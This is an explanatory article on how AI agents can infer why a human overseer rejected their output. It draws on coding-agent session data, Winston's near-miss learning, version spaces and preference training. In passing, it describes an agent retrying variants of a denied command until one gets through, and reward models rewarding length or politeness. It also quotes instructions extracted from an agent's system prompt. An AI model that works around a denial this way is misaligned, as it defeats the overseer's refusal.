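# Inferring the reason behind a rejection when humans correct an AI agent

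## What a rejection tells an agent and what it leaves open

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that not only answers questions but also takes actions, such as editing files, running commands, and drafting and sending messages. People who use agents review some of this work and reject some of it, often without saying why, which leaves the agent to infer the reason. Researchers in concept learning, the philosophy of explanation, psychology and robotics studied versions of this problem long before language models existed.

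A coding agent has just fixed a bug and asks permission to run a command that commits the change and pushes it to the main branch, the copy of the code that the whole team shares. The user presses "deny" without adding a comment.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model has standing instructions for when a user denies a tool call. It must not repeat the exact same call, and it should "think about why the user has denied the tool call", adjust, and ask the user if it cannot work out the answer. This wording comes from *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, a copy of the instructions extracted from a session with the model Sonnet 4.6, so current versions may differ. In its developer guide to approvals, Anthropic instead asks whoever denies a call to send a message explaining why, which the model sees and may act on. However, the sample program in that guide offers only a yes-or-no prompt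 and treats any input other than "y" as a denial, so a typo also reaches the agent as a refusal.

### Which part, why, and how far

The overseer is the person who reviews the agent's work. An output is anything the agent produces or proposes, including an action awaiting permission. A rejection is the overseer's refusal of an output, with or without a stated reason. A correction is any reaction that marks an output as wrong, including rejections, edits, replacements and comments. The reason behind a rejection consists of the feature of the output that led the overseer to refuse it and the principle that makes this feature matter.

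A rejection without a comment does not show which part of the output was at fault. The denied command would have made a commit, attached a message, and pushed it to a particular branch. The user may object to any of these, or to the bug fix itself, which they may not have finished reading. A comment may not settle the question either. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of recorded sessions with coding agents, includes a session in which the agent evidently knew that something about an animation was wrong but kept changing the wrong parameter, even as the user kept correcting it.

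Even if the agent correctly identifies the push to the main branch as the problem, it may not know why the user objected. The user may want a colleague to review the change first, may want the tests to run, or may know that the team has frozen the code until a release goes out tonight. Each reason calls for a different next step. An agent that has the right feature but the wrong principle, such as assuming the user wanted tests when they wanted a review, will run the tests, see them pass, and ask to push again.

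A rejection can also leave its scope unclear, meaning the range of future situations it applies to. A user who rejects a push may object to that push only, to every push to the main branch, or to every action that other people can see. Under the Claude Code instructions, approval for one push covers only what the user specified and does not carry over to all contexts. For denials, the only firm rule is a ban on repeating the identical call. Read literally, this rule leaves the model to judge whether the denial also covers any other call.

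These questions are separate, but answering one can help answer another. An objection based on the release freeze expires tomorrow, while one based on the lack of review probably holds for as long as the project does. Until the agent can tell which reason applies, it has a set of candidate reasons, those consistent with everything it has seen so far. It draws them from its hypothesis space, the full set of reasons it can consider.

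### How users react in recorded sessions

Most users say more than "no". The September 2026 release of SWE-chat contains almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user messages from developers who agreed to have their work with coding agents logged publicly. Baumann and colleagues sort the messages by whether and how the user resists what the agent has just done, and count interruptions separately. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns 109 recorded sessions into a test for new agents, with a language model playing the original user. It also distinguishes asserting a fault from hinting at one. Both teams use "correction" in a narrower sense than the one defined above.

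| Reaction | Definition | What it adds to a bare "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection (Baumann and colleagues) | The user refuses or reverts the work without offering a specific correction | Nothing |
| Correction (Baumann and colleagues) | The user supplies missing information, points out an error or changes the direction | Usually the part at fault, sometimes the reason |
| Failure report (Baumann and colleagues) | The user reports that the output does not work | A symptom |
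| Interruption (Baumann and colleagues) | The user stops the agent in the middle of its turn | The moment at which the user objected |
| Redirect (Wu and colleagues) | The simulated user steers the agent off an unproductive course | A better course |
| Nudge (Wu and colleagues) | The user implies doubt without asserting a defect | Less than a "no", since the work may be fine |

The boundary between rejections and corrections is blurry. Baumann and colleagues' example of a rejection is a user who reverts the agent's work and then asks for a completely different approach, which is close to their definition of a correction. Their corrections also include messages in which the user has simply changed the plan ("actually, let's do X instead"). Such a message shows that the user doesn't want the output, but the agent may have made no mistake, and if it then looks for a flaw in its work, it will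 find a false one.

An agent can infer something about a user's objection from when the user interrupts. In one session, a user asked an agent to update a README file, stopped it when it began running installation commands, and repeated the request word for word. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was the one that closes its planning phase, although that step makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Many users evidently read the plan and object before the agent changes any code. The timing then narrows the objection to something in the plan, but it doesn't identify which part, and the plan may be several pages long.

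*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tries to recover the reasons behind users' reactions. It counts an action as pushed back on if the user corrected, objected to or reverted it. Language models then use each recording to list what the user wanted, the criteria by which the user accepted or refused work (for example, a fix must not skip the failing test), and the conditions under which each request came up. A simulated user working from this list should object to a commit only if it is premature, which replaying the old messages in order could not achieve.

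One test of the method ran two agents on each of 89 sessions, one instructed to repeat the actions that the real user had pushed back on and the other to avoid them. If the simulated user has roughly the right reasons for objecting, the avoiding agent should reach more of the user's goals with fewer reminders. The avoiding agent won on 52 tasks and lost on 23, a win rate of 66.3% with ties counted as half. With the simulator from SWE-Together, which chooses when to send the user's recorded messages, the rate was 55.6%, too close to chance to mean much. So the inferred criteria carry over to actions the user never saw.

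In about half of the SWE-WhatIf replays, the simulated user also asked for extra work, such as another round of checks, that the real user had never requested. The language models that wrote the criteria had read the whole session, including what the user said later, whereas an agent that has just received a denial has seen the session only up to that point.

### How often users push back

In the Claude Code sessions of *SWE-chat*'s September release, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in another 4.5% of turns, or about half the time in total. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in about 3% of turns. The abstract for the first release, in the spring, gave a combined rate of 44% for pushback and interruptions. The sessions come from early adopters of an open-source logging tool, who are not typical users, and about 16% are from the toolmaker's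 own repository, so the rates may be different inside a company.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt for a language model playing a software developer, with the instruction to "match these broad rates": about 55% of user messages with no pushback, 30% with a correction and 7% with a failure report, plus an occasional outright rejection. These rates are instructions to the model rather than measurements of user behavior. An automatic procedure wrote the prompt by generating a user's next message, comparing it with what the real user wrote at that point in a SWE-chat session, and revising the prompt to reduce the mismatch.

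The finding that 45% of messages contain pushback is well supported, since it agrees with what Baumann and colleagues measured. The division into 30% and 7% is less reliable, partly because Li and colleagues drew at most one follow-up message from each session, and partly because the labels came from a language model that agreed with human annotators on only 67 of 100 test messages. If the figures are roughly right, about 8% of messages remain for rejections, takeovers, changed requirements and clarifying questions combined. Bare rejections would then be a small minority of what users send, and the agent would usually get at least a hint of the reason.

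*PersonaForge* (2026), a framework for simulating users, reports that users explicitly signal an error in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions. This looks lower than the SWE-chat figure because it measures something different. It is a share of sessions rather than turns, and it counts corrections using a list of correction words, so it misses users who just restate their request. Of the corrections it counted, 36% came after the agent had run a tool, when users had a result to react to.

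Wu and colleagues counted corrections per task, treating a nudge as a fifth of an explicit correction. Across seven models, the average ranged from 1.38 for Claude Opus 4.8, which solved the most tasks, to 2.17 for MiniMax-2.7, which solved the fewest. The correlation between success rate and correction was −0.92, so a better agent gets fewer corrections from which to learn what its overseer objects to. The users were simulated, although four human judges could not reliably tell the simulated sessions from the real ones.

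In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a denial like the one in the opening case is rare. Anthropic suspects that many approvals are habit, which makes them weaker evidence that the user endorsed each command. In response, it made auto mode the default on most plans. The agent works for longer in this mode without stopping for approval, so users now see fewer commands. This is an example of sparse oversight, in which people review or correct only a small share of an agent's outputs.

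### Rejections as training data

An agent can use a rejection to change what it does next, and developers can collect rejections and train on them. The usual training format is the preference pair, which consists of two outputs for the same request, one marked preferred and the other rejected. If the user in the opening case denies the push and then approves a request for a colleague's review, those two commands could form a pair.

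A developer can use many such pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that gives an output a higher score the more likely people are to prefer it. The developer then adjusts the agent's own model so that its outputs score better. A preference pair contains both outputs and the verdict but not the reason, so what the reward model learns to reward depends on patterns in the rest of the data. If the preferred outputs there also tend to be longer or more polite, the reward model can learn to reward length or politeness instead of the quality people were actually judging.

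### An office agent that drafts emails

Coding sessions are good evidence about how people react, but they are messy to reason about, so a smaller case is useful. An office agent drafts emails, and an overseer sends each draft or deletes it. So far the overseer has accepted one. It had four features:

- It went to an existing customer.
- It quoted no price.
- A colleague had read it.
- It was formal.

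The overseer's standard requires some of these features, but the agent does not know which ones. A draft passes only if it has every required feature, and the other features don't affect the result.

Suppose an overseer accepts an agent's email that is formal, goes to an existing customer, quotes no price and has been read by a colleague. The acceptance shows that these four features together are enough, but not whether the formal tone or the colleague's reading was necessary. The agent then writes a chatty draft to a new customer, quotes a price and shows it to nobody, and the overseer deletes it without comment. At least one of the four missing features must have mattered, but the agent cannot tell which ones did.

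Even if the agent learned that the price was the problem, the reason would still be unclear. Prices might change every week, in which case a quote with an expiry date might be fine, but an expiry date wouldn't help if only the sales team may quote prices. The agent also wouldn't know whether the objection covers a text message to the same customer, or a price the customer mentioned first.

The example is easier for the agent than an office would be. This overseer never makes mistakes or changes the standard, whereas Baumann and colleagues found sessions in which the user reversed the goal halfway through. The agent can also see all four features, and no other feature matters.

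## Learning from outputs that were almost acceptable

In the email example, the overseer deleted a draft that differed from the accepted one in all four features, so the agent could not tell which had mattered. Suppose instead that both drafts were formal, went to an existing customer and had been read by a colleague, but only the deleted one quoted a price. The deletion would then have shown that the price was the problem. A near miss is a rejected output like this, which differs from an acceptable one in a single relevant respect.

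The idea goes back to Patrick Winston, who as a doctoral student at MIT wrote a program that learned from near misses. He described it in *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970) and again in a 1975 book chapter. The program learned to recognize simple structures made of toy blocks. It is far cruder than a language model, but people can inspect every step it takes after a rejection, including the steps where it can go wrong.

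### How the program learned what an arch is

Marvin Minsky supervised the thesis, and his *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, written with Papert (1971), describes a four-scene lesson given to the program. In the first scene, two upright blocks hold up a third that lies across them. The program picks out the separate blocks and builds a network, with a node for each block and labelled arrows for relations such as "supports". The teacher says that this is an arch, and the program stores the network under that name. The network records only relative positions, so it also fits an arch with quite different proportions. But it doesn't show which relations an arch needs and which just happened to be in this example.

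In the second scene the two uprights touch. The program compares the new network with everything it has stored, including tables and towers, finds that the arch is the closest match, and tentatively calls the scene an arch. The comparison also produces a description of the difference: the uprights are in contact. When the teacher says that this is not an arch, the program has to change its description of an arch to exclude the scene, which it does by marking contact between the uprights as forbidden.

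In the third scene, which is also not an arch, the top block does not rest on the uprights. The missing support is the most prominent difference, so the program marks support as required. Before this scene, support was only a feature the first arch happened to have.

The fourth scene has a wedge on top instead of a brick, and the teacher accepts it. Winston had the program find the smallest class it already has that contains both, which is "prism", rather than record that the top must be "a brick or a wedge". If the top had been a pyramid, the smallest such class would have been "object", and the program would have allowed any block there. The program's final description is a prism resting on two upright blocks that do not touch.

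Minsky and Papert point out that this is not quite what an adult means by an arch, since it leaves out the opening underneath. They compare the program with a child building an obstacle for a toy car. The child can reach the same description by trial and error, because the car can't get through when the uprights touch. But the child also knows what the gap is for. Two uprights a hair's width apart would fit the program's description and still stop the car. In the terms used for rejections, the program has found the feature but not the principle, so its rule has the wrong scope.

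### When the rejected scene differs in several ways

Suppose the teacher had carelessly built the second scene with both touching uprights and a wedge on top, and then rejected it. The program could forbid contact, wedges, or both, and nothing in the scene would favor one choice over the others. If it forbade wedges, it would reject valid arches with wedges on top until someone showed it one and told it that the scene was an arch.

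*A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning* (Porter, 1983) describes two sources of ambiguity in learning from a rejected scene. Several features might explain the rejection, and even after the program picks one, there may be several ways to tighten the description. Restricting rejected scenes to near misses, which Porter defines as differing from the current description in only one feature, reduces both problems. If the program still chooses wrongly, it goes back and tries another option only when a later scene contradicts its choice.

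Accepted scenes need no such restriction. If the teacher accepts an arch that differs from the description in five ways, all five differences are evidently allowed, and the program can loosen the description on all five at once. Similarly, if the overseer had sent the email agent's chatty draft to a new customer, the agent would have learned from that one email that neither the formal tone nor the existing customer was required. An output that differs from the description in many ways therefore teaches the agent a lot if the overseer accepts it, but very little if the overseer rejects it without comment. This assumes that the overseer actually judged the output and didn't accept it out of habit.

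Winston's program coped with several differences by ranking them. Minsky and Papert write that in a world of blocks, support and contact should count for more than color or shape. They add that another domain might need a different ranking, "lest learning be slow or simply wrong". A coding agent that ranks failing tests highest will attribute most rejections to them, including one where the user rejected a push because they wanted a colleague to review it.

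Before the program can list any differences, it has to decide which block in the new scene corresponds to which block in its description, and this step can also fail. Matching is easy when the scenes are nearly alike, and Porter notes that Winston avoided the hard cases by expecting the teacher to keep them alike. *The Winston-Plotkin-Young-Linz Learning Program* (Bundy, 1981) documents a later reconstruction that tries every possible pairing and keeps the one with the fewest conflicts, on the assumption that even a rejected scene is almost an example. According to the manual, when the evidence seems contradictory, the program reports this, tries to remake an earlier choice, and then fails. An agent that compares its rejected code with a colleague's complete rewrite has the same problem, because few parts of one version correspond to parts of the other.

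A stricter approach is to avoid guessing. *Using Near Misses to Teach Concepts to a Human Intelligence System* (Barnwell, 2018), an MIT thesis that Winston supervised, presents a program that learns concepts such as revenge from short sentences. It initially treats its first example, "Mary's harming Sue leads to Sue's harming Mary", as the entire definition. Two more accepted examples teach it that other people can fill either role. A rejected one, in which Sue harms Mary accidentally, teaches it that accidents don't count. If an example would require more than a small change to the current definition, the program learns nothing from it and reports this to the teacher. Unlike Winston's program, it applies this rule to accepted examples as well. This avoids false conclusions but discards everything a more distant example could have taught.

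### What learners expect of their teachers

These programs learn quickly because a teacher chooses their examples carefully. Winston's teacher knew what an arch was and what the program had learned so far, and chose each scene to change one thing. Minsky and Papert warn that the same scenes in the wrong order could put the program "irreparably off the track", so it might have to start again from an earlier stage.

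Human learners seem to depend on something similar. In *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, VanLehn (1983) argues that teachers follow unspoken conventions when they divide a skill into lessons, much as speakers follow conventions that help listeners work out what they mean. One such convention is to introduce at most one new alternative per lesson. A pupil who can work out 56 − 23 still has to learn what to do with 56 − 29, where the top digit is too small, and with 56 − 3, where one column has only a single digit. Under the convention, these two cases belong in separate lessons. VanLehn checked textbooks from five publishers and found only one doubtful case. If pupils can rely on the convention, whatever is unfamiliar in a lesson has a single explanation, much as a near miss has a single relevant difference.

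In *Felicity Conditions for Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, VanLehn (1988) tested the convention of teaching one method per lesson and found that it mattered less than expected. A private tutor taught 15 fourth-graders two methods of multiplication, one for multipliers like 50 and the other for multipliers like 45. Eight pupils learned the methods in separate lessons and seven learned both in one lesson. During the lessons, the first group made errors or asked for help at about 9% of the points where they could have gone wrong, and the second group at about 11%, a difference well within chance.

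The pupils then got problems that required combining the methods, such as multiplying by 406. Those who had learned one method at a time mixed up the methods at 38% of the relevant points, against 10% for the others. VanLehn attributes this to a habit of repeating whichever method they had used on the previous problem. The habit always gave the right answer within a single-method lesson, so the tutor never had a reason to correct it.

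With so few pupils, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from the convention. VanLehn also suspects that the order of the material hardly mattered because the tutor cleared up confusion so quickly, and that it may matter more in a classroom. A later chapter, *Getting Out of Order* (2010), similarly concludes that teaching several things at once is safer when someone can clear up the confusion. For an agent, this suggests that an overseer who answers questions can make up for badly chosen examples. The pupils' bad habit points to a different danger. An email agent that wrongly believes every message must be formal will never receive the correction it needs, because its formal messages will be accepted.

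An overseer usually isn't trying to teach the agent. A user who denies a push wants to protect the main branch, and the agent's next example comes from whatever task is next. It is therefore risky for an agent to assume, as Barnwell's program does, that the teacher avoids coincidences, such as using a square as the first example of a rectangle, and that any striking feature of an example is there for a reason. Suppose an overseer spends the morning on one customer's account and deletes three drafts, all to that customer. An agent that assumes the examples were carefully chosen would conclude that the customer was the reason for the deletions.

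### When an agent's rejected output is a near miss

When no teacher chooses the examples, the agent has to find near misses in its own work and the overseer's response to it. The clearest source is a small edit. If the overseer deletes the sentence that quotes a price from an email and sends the rest, the agent has a rejected version and an accepted one that differ only in that sentence. It also learns that the overseer found the rest of the draft acceptable.

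The length of an edit is only a rough guide to how much an agent can learn from it. Changing one word in a push command, from "main" to "staging", changes which branch receives the code, who sees it and perhaps whether it goes out with tonight's release. Any of these could be what the user cared about. Overseers also make changes that matter little to them. Someone who removes the price from an email may also shorten the greeting, and an agent that gives both changes equal weight will start to write curt emails.

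An agent can rarely learn why a thousand-line change was rejected, even when the change was very close to acceptable. The user might have merged it if not for one line that writes a password to a log file, but the agent has never seen the acceptable version without that line. As far as the agent can tell, any of the thousand lines might be at fault, or the user may have rejected the overall approach without reading most of them. If the user then writes a replacement from scratch, the agent can compare the two versions, but they will differ in so many ways that it will learn little about the reason for the rejection.

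If the agent splits a change into ten small ones before submitting it, a rejection shows which one the user objected to, and the other nine may go through. The agent can also revise a rejected output in one respect and propose it again. After the denied push, for example, it might offer to push the same commit to a separate branch. If the user agrees, they probably objected to the destination, although the agent still doesn't know why.

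Minsky and Papert's account of the child at play shows that learning this way without a teacher requires the ability to produce plausible structures, to say roughly what is wrong with a failed one, and to rebuild an earlier version after a collapse. Coding agents can easily restore an earlier version with version control. Working out what was wrong is harder, and a bare "no" gives them little help. When the judge is a person, every variant also takes up some of the overseer's attention. An agent that keeps altering a denied command until some version gets through may be getting around the refusal rather than learning from it, so after one or two attempts it would do better to ask.

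### Near misses in training data

Developers who train on preference pairs also face the problem of too many differences, because two answers that a model writes independently usually differ in length, tone, structure and content at once.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tried to remove the irrelevant differences. They had a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, make small improvements to answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then used each original as the rejected output and its revision as the preferred one. These pairs gave better results than the other kinds they tested. Training on 32,000 of them, with a method designed for the purpose, raised the smaller model's score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, by 7.65 points and closed 45% of its gap to GPT-4-turbo. This is good evidence that minimal revisions make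 useful training data, but weaker evidence that the model learns the reasons for rejections, since a general benchmark doesn't show whether it picked up what was wrong with any particular answer.

A separate question is how close to correct the rejected output should be. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, designed an experiment that isolates the effect of wrong answers. They started from Mistral-7B, a small open model, and trained two separate add-ons for it, which they call heads. The positive head learned to produce correct answers to school science questions and the negative head learned to produce wrong ones. To answer a new multiple-choice question, the combined system scores each option *a* for question *q* by

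score(*a*) = log *p*₊(*a* | *q*) − log *p*₋(*a* | *q*),

where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probabilities that the positive and negative heads assign to that option. It then picks the option with the highest score. An answer does well if the positive head finds it likely and the negative head does not.

The untrained model got 60% of the test questions right. Training on all 6,615 correct answers raised this to 66%, and adding the negative head raised it to 81%. Most of the second gain came from increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. The jump also appeared when the positive head was the original model, with no training on correct answers.

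Hamdan and Yuret then varied the wrong answers. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", the correct answer is "table salt". A plausible wrong answer is "salt water", another option for the same question. An irrelevant one is "reduce the energy requirements", from a different science question, and an unrelated one is "is playing the piano", from a different test. Plausible wrong answers helped most, but even unrelated ones brought accuracy to about 70%, higher than with the full set of correct answers alone.

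Plausible wrong answers work best, probably because the positive head is weakest at ruling them out. Training it on correct answers made those answers more likely but barely reduced the probability of the most tempting wrong answer. The negative head never saw a correct answer in training, yet it learned to assign high probability to tempting wrong answers and low probability to correct ones. Subtracting its score therefore corrects this weakness in the positive head.

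Hamdan and Yuret call the plausible wrong answers near misses, but they use the term more loosely than Winston did. "Salt water" is a tempting answer, but it doesn't differ from "table salt" in one feature that the learner can identify. The people who wrote the test had also done some of the teacher's work by supplying tempting options. Some of the gain may have little to do with knowing the right answer. A language model wrote the wrong options in HellaSwag, a second test where accuracy rose from 85% to 96%, so the negative head could have learned partly to recognize machine-written text.

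The method is also hard to use for writing because it scores finished answers instead of producing them. All of the results therefore come from multiple-choice tests. Hamdan and Yuret doubt that a few hundred wrong answers could teach the model much new science. They think the training brought out knowledge the model already had. But an overseer's objection may depend on something the model never learned, such as a rule that only the sales team may quote prices. The agent then has to work out the rule from the rejections themselves.

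## Keeping every reason that still fits

When Winston's program could explain a rejected scene in several ways, it chose one explanation and revisited that choice only if a later scene contradicted it. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell developed a method that instead keeps every explanation that fits all the examples so far. These explanations form the version space.

### Ordering the candidates

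In the email example, each candidate is a set of required features, and it allows any email that has all of them. The overseer's standard might require any combination of the four features or none, so there are 16 candidates. The simplest method is to list all 16 and cross off those that a new verdict contradicts. Mitchell (1997), in *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, calls this "list-then-eliminate" and considers it unrealistic for all but trivial problems, because the list gets too long. With 30 features, there are more than a billion candidates.

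Mitchell's own method, candidate elimination, avoids keeping a full list of candidates by ordering them from specific to general. One candidate is more general than another if it allows everything the other allows and more. For example, "a colleague must have read it" is more general than "a colleague must have read it and it must be formal". Some pairs, such as "it must be formal" and "a colleague must have read it", have no order because each allows emails that the other forbids.

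With this ordering, the agent only has to store the two boundaries of the version space. The specific boundary contains the strictest candidates that still fit the examples, and the general boundary contains the most lenient ones. Mitchell proves that the version space consists of these candidates and every candidate between them.

Before any examples, the specific boundary allows nothing and the general boundary allows everything. The agent updates both after each verdict:

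- If the overseer accepts an output, the agent deletes any candidate on the general boundary that forbids it, and loosens each candidate on the specific boundary just enough to allow it.
- If the overseer rejects an output, the agent deletes any candidate on the specific boundary that allows it, and tightens each candidate on the general boundary just enough to forbid it. If there are several ways to tighten a candidate, the agent keeps all those that still fit the accepted outputs.

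After the accepted email with all four features, the strictest candidate requires all four and the most lenient requires nothing. Suppose the overseer then rejects an email that has every feature except that a colleague hasn't read it. The most lenient candidate would have allowed this email, so the agent has to tighten it. Requiring formality wouldn't help, because the rejected email was formal. Requiring a chatty tone would rule out the rejected email, but also the accepted one. The only option left is to require that a colleague has read the email, which becomes the new general boundary.

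If the rejected email had lacked all four features, there would have been four ways to tighten the lenient candidate, one for each feature. Candidate elimination keeps all four on the general boundary until later examples rule them out. It therefore reaches the same result in whatever order the examples come, whereas the wrong order could lead Winston's program into an error it couldn't recover from.

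Mitchell illustrates the method with a program that predicts on which days a friend will enjoy a water sport. It describes each day by six features, such as the sky and the wind, which gives 973 different candidates. After three good days and one bad day, six candidates remain, and the program can store them as one strict candidate and two lenient ones.

The updates get much slower when candidates describe relations between objects, as they do for toy blocks. VanLehn (1989), in *Efficient Specialization of Relational Concepts*, shows that tightening the general boundary is then NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. VanLehn's program Sierra, which learned procedures from examples, often needed 30 hours or more to process a few rejected examples. A more efficient version of the same search cut this to a minute or two.

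### How much each verdict rules out

The email example has 16 candidates, each a different set of required features. An email that lacks *k* of the four features meets the requirements of 2^(4−*k*) candidates, those that require only features the email has. A rejection rules out these candidates and leaves 16 − 2^(4−*k*), while an acceptance rules out all the others and leaves 2^(4−*k*).

| Features the email lacks | Candidates left if the overseer rejects it | Candidates left if the overseer accepts it |
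|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 14 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 1 |

A near miss cuts the candidates in half, whereas rejecting the email that lacked all four features ruled out only "nothing is required".

Now suppose the overseer rejects the email that lacks only the colleague's reading. Three more accepted emails, each lacking one of the other features, are enough to identify the standard:

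| Email | Verdict | Strictest candidate | Most lenient candidate | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has all four features | Accepted | All four features | Nothing | 16 |
| No colleague has read it | Rejected | All four features | Colleague's reading | 8 |
| Chatty | Accepted | Existing customer, no price, colleague's reading | Colleague's reading | 4 |
| To a new customer | Accepted | No price, colleague's reading | Colleague's reading | 2 |
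| Quotes a price | Accepted | Colleague's reading | Colleague's reading | 1 |

The agent can infer from the rejection that a colleague must read each email, but not whether the other three features are also necessary. It needs the acceptances to learn that they aren't. An agent that learned only from rejections would still have eight candidates here.

The agent could have tried to save time by sending a single chatty email that quoted a price to a new customer and had been read by a colleague. If the overseer had accepted it, only one of the eight candidates would have remained, but a rejection would have left seven. Mitchell recommends choosing an example that half of the remaining candidates allow, because either verdict then removes half of them. An office agent can rarely choose its examples this way, since it has to write whatever email is due next, and a draft that it expects to fail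 half the time wastes the overseer's attention.

### Acting before the reason is known

An agent often doesn't need to know which candidate is right. Suppose two candidates remain. One requires only that a colleague read the email before it is sent, and the other also forbids quoting a price. If a colleague has read the next email and it contains no price, both candidates allow it and the agent can send it. If no colleague has read it, both forbid it. The agent only has to ask when a colleague has read the email and it quotes a price.

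Mitchell points out that when all the remaining candidates agree about an output, the agent can be as confident in that verdict as if only the correct candidate were left. The agent can check for agreement without going through every candidate. If an output satisfies all the strictest candidates, it satisfies every candidate, and if it fails all the most lenient ones, it fails every candidate.

The same approach works for the denied push. If the agent gets a review, runs the tests and waits until the release is out, it has addressed all three possible reasons for the denial and can ask to push again without knowing which one was right.

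If the user only wanted the tests, an agent that satisfied every reason that still fit has wasted a day and a colleague's time. An email agent that always did this would never write to a new customer or quote a price. An agent can act without asking when every remaining reason allows the action, but if it never does anything else, it will stay as strict as it was after the first accepted email.

When the candidates disagree, the agent can use the share of them that allow an output as a rough forecast of acceptance. *Online Evidence-Containment Prediction over Text Spans under Distinct Queries* (2026) proves that the squared errors of these forecasts add up to at most half the natural logarithm of the initial number of candidates, no matter how many outputs follow. For 16 candidates, this limit is about 1.4. The proof assumes that the true standard is among the candidates and that every verdict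 follows it.

### When no candidate is left

Overseers make mistakes, and candidate elimination can't recover from even one. Suppose the true standard is that a colleague must have read the email, and the overseer absent-mindedly sends one that nobody has read but that has the other three features. The agent deletes all eight candidates that require a colleague to have read the email, including the true one, and no later example can bring it back. The eight remaining candidates all allow unread emails of this kind, and because the agent treats unanimity as a sign that acting is safe, it sends them with full confidence.

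If the overseer later rejects such an email, that rejection rules out the remaining eight candidates and leaves the version space empty. The agent can then detect that something went wrong, but it can't tell which verdict was the mistake. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts, probably often out of habit, so an agent may also collect many mistaken acceptances before a rejection reveals the problem.

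The version space can also become empty when the overseer makes no mistakes. Suppose the overseer only needs prices checked, so an email must either quote no price or have been read by a colleague. The overseer accepts the original email, then an unread one without a price, then one with a price that a colleague has read. The agent concludes that neither feature is necessary, which leaves four candidates. The overseer then rejects an unread email with a price, which rules out all four. This happens because no single set of required features can express an either-or standard.

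An empty version space has at least three possible explanations: the overseer gave a mistaken verdict, the overseer's standard lies outside the agent's hypothesis space, or the overseer changed the standard partway through. Each calls for a different response, and asking the overseer is probably the quickest way to find out which one applies.

Including either-or standards from the start might prevent the problem, but their number grows extremely fast as features are added. Even if having a feature never counts against an email, there are 168 ways to combine four features with "and" and "or", compared with 16 sets of required features. For six features, there are more than 7.8 million, compared with 64.

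The learner in *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026), which works out the meanings of words in an invented language by elimination, adds such candidates only when they are needed. With only its basic candidates, it failed on the hard words in all 30 runs. A version extended by hand had 537 candidates, 496 of them either-or rules with two parts. The alternative was to wait until no candidate for a word was left, then show the full record of observations to a language model, which proposed up to five new rules. An ordinary program checked each proposal against the entire record and tested the survivors on four new cases before accepting any. This division of labor makes sense for agents too, since a language model can easily propose a rule such as "only prices need checking", and an ordinary program can reliably check whether a clearly stated rule fits every past verdict. But it doesn't help with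 mistaken verdicts, because a proposal that fits the entire record also fits the mistakes in it.

### Why the agent can't consider everything

An agent needs some restrictions on its hypothesis space, even though they can exclude the true standard, because without them it would never learn anything beyond the cases it had seen. With four yes-or-no features there are 16 possible kinds of email, and an unrestricted standard could accept or reject each kind independently, which gives 65,536 possible standards. Each verdict settles one kind of email and gives no information about the rest. Even after verdicts on 15 kinds, two standards remain, one that accepts the last kind and one that rejects it.

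Riddle (1999) points out in lecture notes that even a vote among the candidates is useless here, because exactly half of them accept any example the learner hasn't seen. The boundaries don't help either. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, explains that the strictest candidate then rejects everything the overseer hasn't accepted, and the most lenient accepts everything the overseer hasn't rejected.

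The textbook illustrates the effect of a restriction with a program that learns which articles a user reads. The program considers only standards that join features with "and", so five articles are enough to reduce the candidates to two: the user reads everything about crime, or everything about crime that isn't local. The program can then predict the user's choice for every article except those about local crime. For example, it predicts that the user won't read a music article that isn't about crime, although it has never seen one. That prediction comes from the restriction, and if the user does read such an article, the version space becomes empty.

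Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, measures how restricted a learner's space of candidates is by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the candidates can sort into accepted and rejected in every possible way. If each candidate is a standard that accepts any email whose length falls within a particular range, then for two emails of different lengths, some range fits any combination of verdicts. For three, no range includes the shortest and the longest but leaves out the one in the middle, so the dimension is two. The lower the dimension, the fewer examples a learner needs before its predictions become reliable.

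Haussler's results suggest a compromise on either-or standards: a learner can allow "or" only between values of the same feature, such as "the recipient is a customer or a supplier". Each "or" then adds about as much to the bound on the dimension as one more requirement would, so the learner can allow a few. But this wouldn't cover the overseer who checks only prices, because that overseer's standard joins two different features.

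Haussler also compares two ways of picking one candidate from those that fit. The number of examples the learner needs may grow in proportion to the number of features if it picks the strictest candidate, but only with the logarithm of that number if it picks the one with the fewest requirements. This matters for a coding agent, since a code change may have thousands of features and the user probably objects to one or two. Finding the shortest list of requirements is NP-hard, but it works nearly as well for the learner to repeatedly add the requirement that explains the most remaining rejections until all are explained. The guarantees assume that the examples are a random sample of the cases the agent will face later. An agent's own outputs are not a random sample, because it stops producing the kinds that it believes the overseer will reject.

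All of these methods start from a list of features that somebody has already written down. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) objects that an organization may not know which feature its decisions depend on, or may not have a word for it. In the email example, someone had to notice that it matters whether a colleague has read the draft.

### How well language models eliminate candidates

A language model doesn't need to be given a list of features, because it can name features of an output itself. But it may name the wrong ones or keep some that the evidence rules out. Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, tested both abilities with images. Their Gavagai Benchmark is named after an example by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which someone says an unfamiliar word, "gavagai", when a rabbit appears. The word could refer to the rabbit, part of it, or some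 other property of the scene.

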